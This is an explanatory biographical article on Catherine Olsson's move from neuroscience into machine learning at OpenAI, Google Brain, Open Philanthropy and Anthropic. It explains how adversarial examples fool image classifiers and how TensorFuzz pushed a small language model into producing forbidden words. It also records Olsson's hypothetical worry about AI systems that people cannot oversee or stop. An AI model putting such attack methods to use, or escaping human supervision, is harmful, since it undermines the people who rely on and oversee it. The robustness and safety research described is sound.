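# Catherine Olsson's career: from neuroscience to OpenAI, Google Brain and Anthropic

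## Studies at MIT and NYU, and the decision to leave neuroscience

Catherine Olsson is an American machine learning engineer and researcher. She studied computer science and brain science, and in 2016 she left a PhD in computational neuroscience (the study of the brain through mathematical models). She then worked at OpenAI, Google Brain, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the AI company Anthropic. She was first author of her best-known work, a 2022 paper on induction heads, which are components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text.

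| When | Where | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Before the PhD | MIT | Student, with a double major in computer science and in brain and cognitive science |
| About 2013 to 2016 | New York University (NYU) | PhD student in computational neuroscience; left with a master's degree |
| From 2016 | OpenAI | Software engineer |
| By November 2018 | Google Brain | Research software engineer |
| By July 2020 | Open Philanthropy | Senior program associate |
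| By August 2022 | Anthropic | Member of technical staff |

The entries up to 2018 rest on Olsson's own account. Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed her in *PhD or programming?*, an episode of the careers podcast 80,000 Hours, together with Daniel Ziegler, an OpenAI engineer who had left a PhD at Stanford. The 2013 date is inferred from her statements that she was thinking of leaving in the spring of 2016 and that she stayed three years. In the interview she also mentioned her projects at Google over "this past year", so she had probably arrived there by late 2017. The dates for the last two posts show only that she held them by then. Collins (2020), in *Catherine Olsson ’08*, a profile in the magazine of her old school, describes her as a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, and The Gradient Podcast's *Catherine Olsson and Nelson Elhage* (2022) introduces her as a member of Anthropic's technical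 staff. Collins names Google Brain before OpenAI, and some online profiles give the jobs in that order, but Olsson says clearly that OpenAI came first.

Olsson says she has been interested all her life in something "at the intersection of minds and machines", and the double major matched that interest. She told Wiblin that minds and machines both process information, and that people can program the machines.

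In her later career, the machine side of that interest is the neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic. The network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple cut-off or bend, and passes the outcome to another layer that does the same. The numbers from the last layer are the answer, perhaps a probability that the photograph shows a cat. To train the network, engineers start with random weights, run it on an example, measure how far its answer is from the right one, adjust each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat this a great many times. Deep learning is this kind of training applied to networks with many layers. Engineers choose the data and the measure of error but not what the network learns from them; in Olsson's words, it "learns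 whatever it learns".

### Vision research at NYU

Olsson went from MIT to NYU's Center for Neural Science, where she worked in the lab of Jonathan Winawer, who studies human vision. NYU lists her among his former PhD students, with an M.Phil. and an M.Eng. She left with a master's degree, presumably the M.Phil. The M.Eng. probably comes from MIT, which offers it to its own computer science undergraduates.

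*Normalization by orientation-tuned surround in human V1-V3*, by Fang, Bloem, Olsson, Ma and Winawer, gives a good idea of the laboratory's work. It appeared in December 2023, more than seven years after Olsson had left, but the study's ethics approval has a 2016 file number, so the project probably began around her time there.

V1, V2 and V3 are the first areas of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The paper compares how they respond to gratings, which are straight parallel lines, and to "snakes", which are curved lines running in every direction. Even when the two patterns have about the same contrast, snakes produce roughly twice the response in a brain scanner. The usual model of these areas can't explain this difference. In this model, cells respond to edges at particular orientations, and the activity of the surrounding population then divides their response, an operation neuroscientists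 call normalization. If the divisor depends only on the total contrast in the image, the model predicts the same response to two images of equal contrast, whichever way their lines run.

The researchers compared four models. The first had no normalization and the second had the usual kind. In the third, suppression comes mostly from neighbouring cells tuned to the same orientation. In the fourth, the divisor grows with the standard deviation of activity across the orientation channels, which measures how unevenly the image's contrast is spread over them. For example, suppose eight channels share eight units of contrast. A snake pattern that puts one unit in each channel has a standard deviation of 0, while a grating that puts all eight in one channel has a standard deviation of about 2.6, so the model suppresses the response to the grating much more.

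Both orientation-sensitive models reproduced the doubling, but this alone is weak support because the researchers had built them to do so. Both also predicted that the response to snakes climbs more steeply than the response to gratings as contrast rises, which is stronger support because nobody had designed them to predict it. At low contrast neither pattern is normalized much, so the gap appears only at higher contrast. On the full range of textures, up to 50 images per data set, the third model accounted for 55% to 77% of the variation in responses that the researchers had not used to fit it. The fourth came second every time but better matched recordings from single cells in monkeys, and the researchers left the choice between them open. Each of the four data sets came from one person, two scanned at NYU and two in an earlier study. The models also don't account for where in the visual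 field a pattern appears.

In 2018, Olsson described her own part of neuroscience as model fitting and said she could explain the trade-offs between kinds of Bayesian model fitting. Bayesian fitting starts with a probability for each possible value of a model's unknown quantities, then raises the probability of values that make the observed data likely. It produces a spread of plausible values instead of a single best guess, and the various methods for calculating it trade accuracy against computing time.

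### Leaving the PhD

Olsson had joined the programme because she "wasn't done with these questions yet", and she was excited about the laboratory. But she had nothing specific she wanted to find out about the brain, or a use in mind for what she might learn. She recalls trying to follow all the advice that new PhD students get (read lots of papers, talk to lots of people, publish only at the good conferences) without an aim to help her judge which parts mattered.

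For a long time Olsson was unhappy and could not say why. The lab and the project were good, and she had the skills. She would have left after two years, but NYU was less lenient about leave than Stanford, where Ziegler went on leave after two weeks. She therefore spent a third year trying unsuccessfully to make the PhD work. Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that she eventually realised she was allowed to leave because she was unhappy, without first knowing why.

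By her account, Olsson decided to leave before she understood why, and she calls her later explanations hypotheses. Neuroscience research was comparatively solitary, and it took a long time to learn whether anything had succeeded, while software engineering is more often done in teams and gives faster feedback. She also came to wonder whether her research would matter. She says some people can get through a PhD on pure curiosity about how a thing works, but she needs curiosity to be part of something larger. She was speaking more than two years later, when she had a job that suited her better, so hindsight may have simplified her account.

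She therefore advises students to start a PhD with a clear goal, though it is fine if the goal changes. She compares a PhD to a hackerspace, a shared workshop full of tools. Someone who brings a project, even a toy one they will later throw away, can start using the equipment on it, but someone who just starts plugging things together will produce nothing.

She also recommends that people consider doing something else between an undergraduate degree and a PhD. Undergraduates get assigned tasks all the time and PhD students hardly ever do, so a student who goes straight from one to the other has had little chance to learn how they work without set steps. Olsson sees this as a matter of experience rather than a fixed trait. People can get that experience at lower stakes through side projects, or in a job where the manager leaves a fifth of the week unstructured.

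Olsson still thinks a PhD is a great way to learn from a mentor with very sharp research intuition, or to spend several years on a project that no employer would make room for. If a year of mentoring would be enough, she suggests a residency or fellowship at a research laboratory. She thinks a PhD in an unrelated part of theoretical computer science could prepare someone well for AI safety, meaning research to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because it is easier to learn how to do research in a well-established field. She accepts the common advice to choose a university with two or three professors one would be happy to work with, but she thinks it is equally reasonable to go for the sake of one person and leave if it doesn't work out.

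Olsson and Ziegler both said they were learning more in their jobs than they would have in a PhD. Neither had finished one, so they could compare their jobs only with the early years of a PhD, or in Ziegler's case the first two weeks. Olsson's advice about having a goal seems more reliable because it draws on three years of her own experience, though it may apply less to the people she describes as motivated only by curiosity.

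### The job at OpenAI

Olsson expected that leaving neuroscience would mean duller work, such as data science at a company she didn't care about, though she would at least have colleagues and a quicker pace. In the spring of 2016, while still considering whether to leave, she wrote to several possible employers. One message went to Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, which was then a few months old. Brockman had also gone to MIT, and she knew him slightly. She told him she had heard about his company and asked if it had any jobs. OpenAI was hiring software engineers.

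OpenAI gave her a trial task to do in her afternoons and evenings, which was to build an API (an interface that lets other programs use a piece of software) for one of its tools. It went well. She said that she was about to go on holiday and would gladly do more trials afterwards, then moved to San Francisco without a firm offer. She calls the move "a bit of a leap of faith", though a hedged one, since the city had plenty of other jobs she would have liked. OpenAI hired her, and her first project there was software that turned computer games into training environments for AI.

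Olsson is frank that she was drawn to deep learning partly because it was on the rise and offered prestige and high pay. She also had many friends who worried about the long-term effects of AI, and she wanted to go somewhere people were discussing them and "see what's up". If she was going to work in the field, she preferred an organisation that put the benefit of humanity first. Her concern grew stronger after she joined OpenAI, where she had the impression that very few people were thinking seriously about the long term. This persuaded her to consider it in her career decisions. When Wiblin and Harris asked whether learning more had made her more or less worried, she said that at first it had made her more worried, because she had come to see how many ways things could go badly, from ordinary surveillance to catastrophe.

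The post was for a software engineer, and laboratories draw further distinctions that matter for the rest of her career. A research scientist, in Olsson's description, has more experience of choosing research questions and leading projects. A research engineer concentrates on implementation: turning an idea into working code, making it run fast or at large scale, and finding out why it fails. She warns that the titles are approximate, and that four kinds of skill are a better guide:

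- ordinary software engineering, such as building a dashboard where researchers can follow their experiments;
- machine learning implementation, such as coding an algorithm and debugging it;
- research direction, the choice of which problems and approaches to try next;
- theory, such as proving a limit on how well a system can learn.

Research engineers mostly do the second, with some of the first and third, while scientists tend to be stronger in the last two. Ziegler guessed that perhaps 75% of a machine learning researcher's work is the same as an engineer's.

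Olsson attributes her hiring at OpenAI partly to her enthusiasm for a very small organisation that was still forming, and to her ability to code things she had never seen before. Neuroscience had also given her some statistical maturity and a little experience with Theano, an early software library for neural networks. But she insists that luck played a huge part. If she had decided to quit in a different year, OpenAI would not have been hiring rapidly, and her life would have looked different. She concludes that people who are struggling to get into the field may already have the skills and just not have found an opening. She says they can improve their odds by talking to people in the field or writing blog posts that get noticed.

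The details of the story support her account, and they suggest she was also lucky to already know someone to write to, which she doesn't dwell on. Ziegler's experience shows how much the year and the job could matter. He joined OpenAI's safety team as a research engineer in 2018, after six weeks of reading one or two papers a day and reimplementing a handful of their algorithms, because the interview would test exactly that. Olsson was hired two years earlier, for a different sort of job, after messaging an acquaintance and spending a few evenings programming.

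## Engineering and research at OpenAI and Google Brain

### Universe

Olsson's first project at OpenAI was Universe, software for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A program called an agent observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, such as points in a game. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. Researchers therefore need environments in which to train their agents.

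Universe was an attempt to turn any computer program into an environment. As OpenAI describes it, the software packs a program into a Docker container (a sealed bundle of everything it needs to run) and gives the agent what a human user would have: the pixels on the screen and a virtual keyboard and mouse. Nobody has to see or change the program's source code. OpenAI released it in December 2016, with a thousand environments according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's OpenAI unveils new virtual playground to train computers*. OpenAI's announcement, *Universe* (2016), gives the aim as training a single agent on any task a human can complete with a computer. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that he hoped for general-purpose algorithms that could apply experience from many domains to a new problem.

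Researchers did not take up Universe, and OpenAI later deprecated it in favour of another library, Retro. Olsson gave Wiblin and Harris two reasons. The first was that Universe ran only in real time, while reinforcement learning takes an enormous amount of practice. A simulator running at a hundred times normal speed can give an agent a thousand hours of play in ten hours, but Universe needed the full thousand, or many copies of the game running side by side. The second was that the environments varied in quality, so researchers could not be sure what reward signal their agent was receiving. They preferred a few environments they knew intimately. In 2018 Olsson still thought something like Universe would be a good test of whether agents can transfer skills between tasks, but she considered it the wrong next step for the field.

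### Measuring progress at Dota 2

Olsson then moved to OpenAI's project on Dota 2, a computer game played by two teams of five. The project was just starting, and she worked on the system for evaluating how well the AI agent played.

This was difficult because the agent trained by self-play, against copies of itself. Its opponent was always as strong as it was, so it won half its games whether it played well or badly. The team therefore saved versions of the agent during training, played earlier and later ones against each other, and ranked them by the results.

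The Elo system from chess shows how such a ranking works. It gives each player a number, and the gap between two numbers predicts the result. If A has rating Ra and B has rating Rb, A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)).

Suppose Monday's version of an agent has a rating of 1000 and Tuesday's has 1200. Tuesday's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76, so it should win roughly 76 games in 100. Its expected score against itself is 0.5, a tie that is uninformative. If Wednesday's version beats Tuesday's at the same rate, its rating is 1400 and its predicted win rate against Monday's is 91%, even if the two never play each other.

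After each game, the system moves rating points from the loser to the winner, and it moves more when the result is unexpected. If a game can move at most 32 points, Tuesday's version would gain about 8 for beating Monday's and lose about 24 for losing to it. A single rating can still be misleading, because an agent may learn to beat its latest predecessor while forgetting how to beat an older one.

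The project's main publication is *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). The team tracked the agent's progress with TrueSkill, a rating system that also records how uncertain each rating is. During training, the agent played against its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%. Olsson is one of the paper's 25 authors, who are listed alphabetically, and the statement of contributions lists her among the people who built the training system for the early one-against-one version of the game.

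The famous results came from OpenAI Five, a later agent that played the full five-a-side game. It trained from June 2018 to April 2019, when Olsson was already at Google. It beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none, and won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. That figure counts as wins the 3,140 games that its opponents abandoned.

The Dota work also qualifies Olsson's point about speed. Berner and colleagues ran their training games at about half normal speed, because this let them run slightly more than twice as many at once. Training depends on the total amount of play, which OpenAI could get from slow games by using thousands of processors. Most researchers who might have used Universe could not afford that many.

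### Google Brain and the rating of image generators

At Google Brain, a basic research group within Google, Olsson joined Ian Goodfellow's team of eight to ten people, who worked on adversarial machine learning. She told Wiblin and Harris that this covers both real adversaries who try to make a model go wrong and artificial ones built into training, as in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and others had introduced in 2014.

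She arrived knowing only a little TensorFlow, Google's software library for neural networks, and learned it on the job. By 2018 she was dividing her time between a project she had devised and colleagues' projects that needed help before a deadline. She spent about a fifth of her time on policy and outreach, such as attending workshops whose organizers wanted someone who understood attacks on machine learning.

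*Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) was probably her own project, since she is its first author. It applies the evaluation method from Dota to GANs. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates how likely each real or generated image is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two kinds apart and the generator to produce images that the discriminator rates as real. Since both improve together, the generator's success against its current opponent is weak evidence of whether its images are getting better, just as with an agent in self-play.

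Existing ways to judge generated images had problems. Human judges vary widely. In one earlier study, a deep learning researcher could spot generated images almost perfectly, while the same images fooled many paid online workers. The common automatic scores rely on a second network already trained to recognise labelled photographs, and a comparable network may not exist for other kinds of data.

Olsson and colleagues instead held tournaments between saved generators and saved discriminators. In each match, a discriminator judged a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones, and the generator scored a win for each image, real or generated, that the discriminator misjudged. Including real images prevented a discriminator from earning a top rating by calling everything fake. The Glicko2 rating system then used the results to estimate each network's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate,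 giving more credit for fooling a strong discriminator than for fooling a weak one.

In the first experiment, the researchers saved 20 versions of one GAN as it learned to generate images of house numbers. The skill ratings rose during training much as a standard score did. When the researchers left out matches between versions from distant stages of training, the simple win rate was no longer informative, but the skill ratings still showed the improvement. Being able to skip matches is useful because the number of possible matches grows with the square of the number of versions.

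They next tested the skill rating on 70,000 hand-drawn apples, for which no suitable recognition network existed. A score based on a house-number classifier was best for the untrained generator. Another score, the Fréchet distance, which compares the statistics of real and generated images, stopped improving at training step 1,300, while the skill rating kept rising as the drawings continued to get better.

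The largest tournament compared six models trained on images of house numbers, including one that wasn't a GAN. Skill rating ranked the best model just below real images, which seems right. The classifier score ranked the same model above real images, and the Fréchet distance ranked it below two of the other models. But the researchers judged by eye which ranking was correct, and they call that judgement anecdotal. The apple result also depends on judgement by eye.

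They also found that the method failed on a toy problem that the generator could solve almost perfectly. Discriminators from step 8,000 onwards gave no useful judgments because they had nothing left to detect. Training discriminators against ten past generators instead of only the current one fixed this. Ratings were also meaningful only within one tournament, and a generator that produced the same perfect image every time would do very well, because the discriminators judged images one at a time. The discriminators also penalised real photographs covered almost entirely with black rectangles less than photographs with a few small rectangles. The paper's evidence is good for using skill rating as an extra check on training, but weaker for using it to decide which of two finished models is better.

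Olsson co-authored two other papers on GANs. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi et al., 2018) used the discriminator after training to discard a generator's less convincing samples. *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?* (2018) examined whether a generator performs better when it responds more evenly to small changes in its input.

### TensorFuzz

*TensorFuzz* is a tool for finding neural network bugs that appear only on rare inputs. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) published the original preprint without Olsson, but she is second of four authors on the conference version (Odena, Olsson and colleagues, 2019).

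TensorFuzz adapts a technique called coverage-guided fuzzing. A fuzzer starts with some valid inputs, changes them at random and runs the program on the results. If a changed input makes the program do something new, such as run a line of code it hadn't run before, the fuzzer keeps that input and makes further changes to it. Over time it reaches parts of the program that purely random inputs would rarely reach. Neural networks need a different measure of novelty, because they run nearly the same lines of code on every input. TensorFuzz keeps an input if the numbers it produces inside the network are further than a set distance from the nearest set already recorded.

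Odena and Goodfellow tested this on three kinds of fault:

- They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with a deliberately unsafe calculation in its code. It reached 98% accuracy, and no image in the data set set off the fault. The fuzzer found an input that produced an invalid number in all 10 runs, while random search failed in all 10.
- They compared a digit network with a copy that stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, a common way to save memory. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images. The fuzzer found small changes that made them disagree for about 70% of the images it tried.
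- In 24 hours it got a small language model to produce six of ten forbidden words, against one for random search.

The digit results are strong evidence that a clean test set can miss real faults, though the first fault was planted. The language-model test is weaker evidence because each method was run only once.

The 2019 version adds property-based testing, in which a programmer states something that should always be true and the tool searches for inputs that break it. Odena and colleagues used it to find broken loss functions (the code that measures a network's error in training) in popular public repositories, and to make TensorFlow faster. Olsson's contribution was probably to this later material, because the preprint already had the basic method and all three tests.

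### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. In the classic case, an attacker changes every pixel of a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice, and the model gives it a completely different label, often with high confidence. This works partly because small changes add up. An attacker who knows how the network works can calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel pushes the answer towards the wrong label. Changing one value by 0.01 might move the model's score by only 0.0001, but a modest colour photograph contains about 150,000 values, and if all of them push in the same direction, the score moves by 15.

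Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that such errors are evidence that today's systems do not learn the concepts people hope they learn, and that researchers need to fix this before anything similar goes into a powerful system. But she thought real attackers were very unlikely to bother with tiny changes to every pixel. She valued the problem as a toy problem for sharpening definitions and methods. It had become a settled line of work with "a crank to turn", where a competent engineer could produce a new attack or defence that everyone would recognise as progress. She thought this work was still fruitful but starting to show weaknesses, and that the field needed a more realistic idea of what an attacker would do.

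Colleagues had similar doubts. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), by Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and others, questioned the security argument for studying small changes.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, September 2018) proposed a contest to move the field forward. Olsson is the fourth of its six authors, and she and Tom Brown, another research engineer on the team, signed Google's public announcement, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (2018). Attackers could submit any image, as long as every human judge agreed that it clearly showed a bird or clearly showed a bicycle.

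Defenders had to build a model that answered "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It could abstain when unsure, but it had to label at least 80% of a set of ordinary images correctly so that it couldn't abstain on everything. Attackers received the model and all its code, and a single confident mistake was enough to break it. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money. Brown and colleagues chose this easy question because people can answer it reliably for any image, so the difficulty of the task can't explain a model's confident mistakes.

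They began with a warm-up that used three known attacks, two that altered pixels and one that shifted and rotated the image. The project's repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists a standard network that Google Brain entered in October 2018. On the 80% of images it was most confident about, the network scored 98.8% when the images were unaltered, 49.5% against the shifts and rotations, and 2.5% and 8.0% against the two pixel attacks. Random guessing would have scored 50%. The main contest was to begin once someone had conclusively solved the warm-up. In 2024 the repository still described the warm-up as under way, so the contest seems never to have opened.

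Olsson returned to the subject in March 2019 with *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, a short forum post that accompanied a longer essay for general readers. She had twice given a talk on why anyone should care about adversarial examples. She answered that they are an unsolved research problem, which is different from a realistic threat, and that experts usually know this but journalists and policy people often miss it. One commenter was less sure about the experts, since many papers present new kinds of adversarial example without explaining why they matter. The commenter suggested that researchers may understand the distinction but feel they have to claim practical importance to get published. That objection is reasonable, and if it is right, the papers contribute to the confusion Olsson describes.

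Even the toy problem has proved very hard. Nicholas Carlini, her co-author on the contest paper, says researchers have written hundreds or thousands of papers on defences, in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. As of 2025 they had still not found a robust defence against small pixel changes, and much of the field had moved on to attacks on language models.

### Collaborators and Olsson's own verdict

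Goodfellow co-authored all five of these Google Brain papers. Augustus Odena, who led the work on TensorFuzz, co-authored four of them, and Brown co-authored three. ML Anthology's conference listing also shows Chris Olah, with whom Olsson later worked at Anthropic, as a co-author of the paper on generator conditioning.

In November 2018, Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that she didn't think her technical output had "yet been that impactful", and that so far she had contributed mainly by taking part in conversations. This modest assessment fits her record up to then. Researchers had not adopted Universe, the contest had not moved beyond its warm-up, and her version of TensorFuzz had not yet appeared. She did not regard the time as wasted, because she thought she needed to do this work before she could have a substantial impact.

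## Advice to engineers and grantmaking at Open Philanthropy

To go with the November 2018 interview, Olsson wrote a guide for software engineers who wanted to move into AI safety as she and Ziegler had done. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that makes the podcast, keeps it on its website. The advice in 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) comes down to five steps:

1. Check the prerequisites. These are a technical degree or comparable experience, enough skill to pass a software engineering interview at Google, an interest in safety and, usually, a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Anyone who meets them can apply at once for the engineering posts that require no machine learning.
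2. Learn the basics of machine learning, through an online course for a few hours a week or through training at work.
3. Spend at least 200 hours implementing and debugging well-known algorithms. This means choosing a subfield that a particular laboratory works on, reading a few dozen of its main papers and rebuilding a few of the algorithms. The work needn't be new or have anything to do with safety.
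4. While planning that practice, write to the team you want to join and ask for feedback. Its manager may say that half the plan is unnecessary.
5. Apply, and name a research area that the organisation actually works on. People who can't get a safety post can look for one that gives them relevant experience, or for a one-year residency.

At eight hours a week, the 200 hours would take about six months. Olsson distinguished four kinds of skill in the interview. The guide assumes ordinary software engineering and teaches machine learning implementation. It leaves out research direction and theory because a new research engineer can borrow a direction from colleagues. Ziegler, for example, compared various groups' work, decided that OpenAI's safety team was the most promising, and joined a research programme that others had designed.

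### Ziegler's six weeks

In January 2018 Ziegler was a strong programmer who knew only basic machine learning. Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, advised him to study deep reinforcement learning and sent him a list of about 50 papers. Ziegler and a housemate read 20 to 30 of them, spending about an hour and a half reading each paper and half an hour discussing it. This took 40 to 60 hours out of six full-time weeks, so most of the time went on code.

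They implemented two families of algorithm. In Q-learning, a network estimates how much reward the agent can expect in total if it takes a given action now. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

target = reward received now + γ × best estimate for the next situation

The discount γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If a move in the game Breakout scores 1 point, the best estimate for the next screen is 10 and γ is 0.99, the target is 10.9. A network that had estimated 8 would adjust its estimate upwards. Policy gradients, the other family of methods, skip these estimates or use them only as an aid, and directly raise the probability of actions that turned out well.

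The two of them spent between two and ten days on each algorithm, testing it first on very easy tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and then on Atari games. With most algorithms they stopped once the code more or less worked. With PPO, a policy-gradient method, they tried to nearly match the performance of OpenAI's own version, and one bug took them a week.

PPO often includes an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping several actions probable so that the agent continues to explore. Their agent's entropy kept collapsing, meaning that its probability became concentrated on a few actions. They turned the bonus up as far as it would go and nothing changed, so they concluded that it wasn't affecting the training. The cause was a TensorFlow function that did not pass the training signal back through one of its inputs. Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris that small choices in how OpenAI's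 version prepared the game images made a bigger difference than the bugs.

Olsson said in the same interview that machine learning is "not that hard" but very frustrating. In ordinary software, a programmer can step through the code to the line where a number goes wrong, but in machine learning there is often no such line. She relied on crude checks, such as whether a network could memorise its training data. She was less keen than Ziegler on starting from papers, which often leave out important tricks. She preferred to read a working implementation until she understood every line, and she had never implemented PPO herself.

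She guessed that most software developers could make the switch if they had the time. The evidence for this was thin. Ziegler had already got into a PhD programme at Stanford, could afford months without a job, and worked 12-hour days with a capable partner for some of the six weeks. He admitted to glossing over gaps in his knowledge at the interview. He also knew of good engineers who had done trials with OpenAI's safety team and found machine learning too much of a pain. His case shows that six weeks can be enough for someone with his background, but he expected most people to need longer.

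### Olsson's views on AI safety

Olsson most often saw people make the mistake of preparing without a particular job in mind. They wanted to "get good at ML" and "work on AI safety", so they read a great deal but weren't ready for any specific role. She thought the phrase "AI safety" was partly to blame. In her view AI safety "is not one thing" but a community of people who like to use the term. Some train agents from human feedback, others prove theorems about decision theory, and her own group at Google studied robustness. Someone choosing among these first has to decide how AI is likely to develop and what would help in that case. When Ziegler said OpenAI's safety team had the best approach, she asked him what problem it was meant to solve. He answered that he expected systems whose reasoning people couldn't oversee, and strong economic pressure to use them before anyone knew how to specify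 what they should do.

Olsson said one possible goal was to expand "the palette of types of outcomes" that people can get from AI. She expected dismal results if engineers could only build systems that maximise a single number, and could neither inspect nor modify them. By this standard, plenty of work at Google Brain was relevant to safety, though hardly anyone there called it that. She included research on fairness because she saw systems that treat people unfairly as evidence that AI already conflicts with human values, and thought that giving such systems more power would not fix them.

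She and Ziegler disagreed about what a concerned person achieves just by working at an AI company. Ziegler thought it was better to have more people there thinking about the long term, even if they made no decisions. Olsson replied that being part of an organisation and "abstractly caring about something is not an impact plan". A person could take an unrelated project for the mentoring, or learn what makes organisations take safe decisions and then work up to an influential position. An ordinary Google engineer could also affect what the company releases. Ziegler's point is plausible, since sympathetic colleagues are probably more willing to listen to a safety team. But Olsson's standard is more useful to someone choosing a job, because it gives them something to check later.

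Olsson thought that people most often left unspoken their disagreement about what to build. The classic thought experiments describe the danger of a highly autonomous agent that makes long-range plans in pursuit of a single objective. Olsson accepted the warning, said that nobody was about to build such an agent, and asked whether people should instead build agents that wash dishes, agents that make important decisions for major powers, or something else. One alternative was amplification, a project of OpenAI's Paul Christiano. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones, other people answer those in the same way, and a model learns to predict the final answer. Such a system gives advice rather than acting in the world. Ziegler added that advice can still do a lot of damage if people follow it without understanding the reasons for it.

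Olsson also thought that people who worried about superintelligence and people who wanted AI to assist humans agreed more than they realised, since both thought it was a mistake to focus too much on powerful autonomous systems. She thought a system could be dangerous without being powerful, since countries might come into conflict over systems they merely believed to be powerful.

### How the advice has aged

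In a note added to the guide in February 2022, 80,000 Hours wrote that the need for software engineers in AI safety seemed even greater than in 2018, and that newcomers needed less knowledge of safety than the guide implies. This supports Olsson's view that the path was shorter than people thought.

The page now also links to the argument that working at a leading AI laboratory might cause harm. Critics say these companies focus mostly on making models more capable and have no workable plan for controlling systems smarter than people. An engineer who joins may therefore speed up something dangerous, while the pay and colleagues make it harder to think about this objectively. In reply, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?* accepts that some roles could do substantial harm and that people should probably avoid them, but argues that many others could lower the chance of a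 catastrophe or influence how a company handles governance and security.

Under both positions, the choice depends on the particular job, which is close to Olsson's demand for a plan. The guide's weakest suggestion is therefore that people who can't get a safety job should gain experience elsewhere, because they could spend years making models more capable. Ziegler thought that if OpenAI hadn't hired him, his team would have been one engineer short for at least six months. If engineers were that hard to replace, an engineer working on capabilities would have made a real difference there too.

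*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic, which Olsson joined next, was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff as its AI agents took on more work. Juniors fell from 27% of technical hires in 2025 to 9% by mid-2026, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff, according to figures from the full report quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). About a third of machine learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

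Juniors' share of hires fell from 27% to 9%, but technical hiring as a whole continued to grow. If it had tripled, the number of juniors hired would have stayed the same. The study therefore doesn't show that the route has closed, and it offers little evidence that experienced engineers would struggle to change fields. The findings are worse for someone like Ziegler, a recent graduate who would probably count as junior. Hiring managers also now put more weight on autonomy and judgement relative to implementation, the skill that the guide's 200 hours teach. Rebuilding PPO may still help a person notice when an agent's code is subtly wrong, but it has probably lost much of its value as proof of ability.

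Anthropic is also an unusual company with a product to sell. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that the report reads like the work of a company that wants to sell shares, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). Evidence from the wider economy is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other work, while experienced workers' employment held steady. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist and co-author of the company's study, saw no significant effect on the American labour market as a whole. The two findings are compatible, because a fall among the youngest workers in some occupations might barely show in national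 figures.

Olsson's advice to ask the team what it needs has held up better than the reading and coding plan, because the team's answer can change. Her reliance on mentors may be harder to copy. She credited each of her skills to someone she had looked up to and imitated, but some employees have told Anthropic that they get fewer chances to mentor or collaborate now that colleagues take questions to its AI model, Claude, first.

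### Funding other people's research

When Wiblin asked in 2018 where she might go next, Olsson said she wanted to combine technical skill, the ability to manage, and good judgment about research directions. By July 2020 she was a senior program associate at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), where she funded technical research on risks from advanced AI. Grantmaking suited part of that ambition, since it consists largely of judging which people and problems deserve support.

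Her best-documented grant is the 2020 class of the Open Phil AI Fellowship. Open Philanthropy names her and Daniel Dewey as the grant's investigators, the staff who examine a proposed grant. They chose 10 PhD students from more than 380 applicants, and Open Philanthropy recommended about $2.3 million for them over five years, an average of about $46,000 per student per year. Dewey is the only investigator named for the 2019 class, which received $2,325,000 in May 2019 (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*), and the 2021 class, which received about $1 million in April 2021 (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class*). Olsson may therefore have worked on the fellowship for only one round.

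The students' subjects were as varied as Olsson's account of the field would suggest. Dan Hendrycks worked on measuring how well models agree with human values, and Ethan Perez on algorithms that might answer questions people can't. Dami Choi was trying to make neural networks train faster, which on its face is ordinary machine learning. In an online discussion, a commenter who signed as Catherine and worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI programme, almost certainly Olsson, objected to a description of the fellows as early-career AI safety researchers, saying that most of them were not. Another commenter replied that the case for funding them must then be quite different. It was different, because Open Philanthropy asked for an interest in AI's long-term effects and left the students to work out which research would be most valuable. It was relying on their judgement, and it takes years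 to assess whether such a decision was right.

Olsson described her own worry about those effects to Collins in 2020. She imagined companies using "virtual staff" for knowledge work and then putting such systems in charge of important business or policy processes. If one of them applied its full intelligence to carrying out a serious mistake, she worried, people might not be able to stop the disruption from spreading. She expected new kinds of machine learning to emerge, and wanted research that would help people predict, understand and supervise them.

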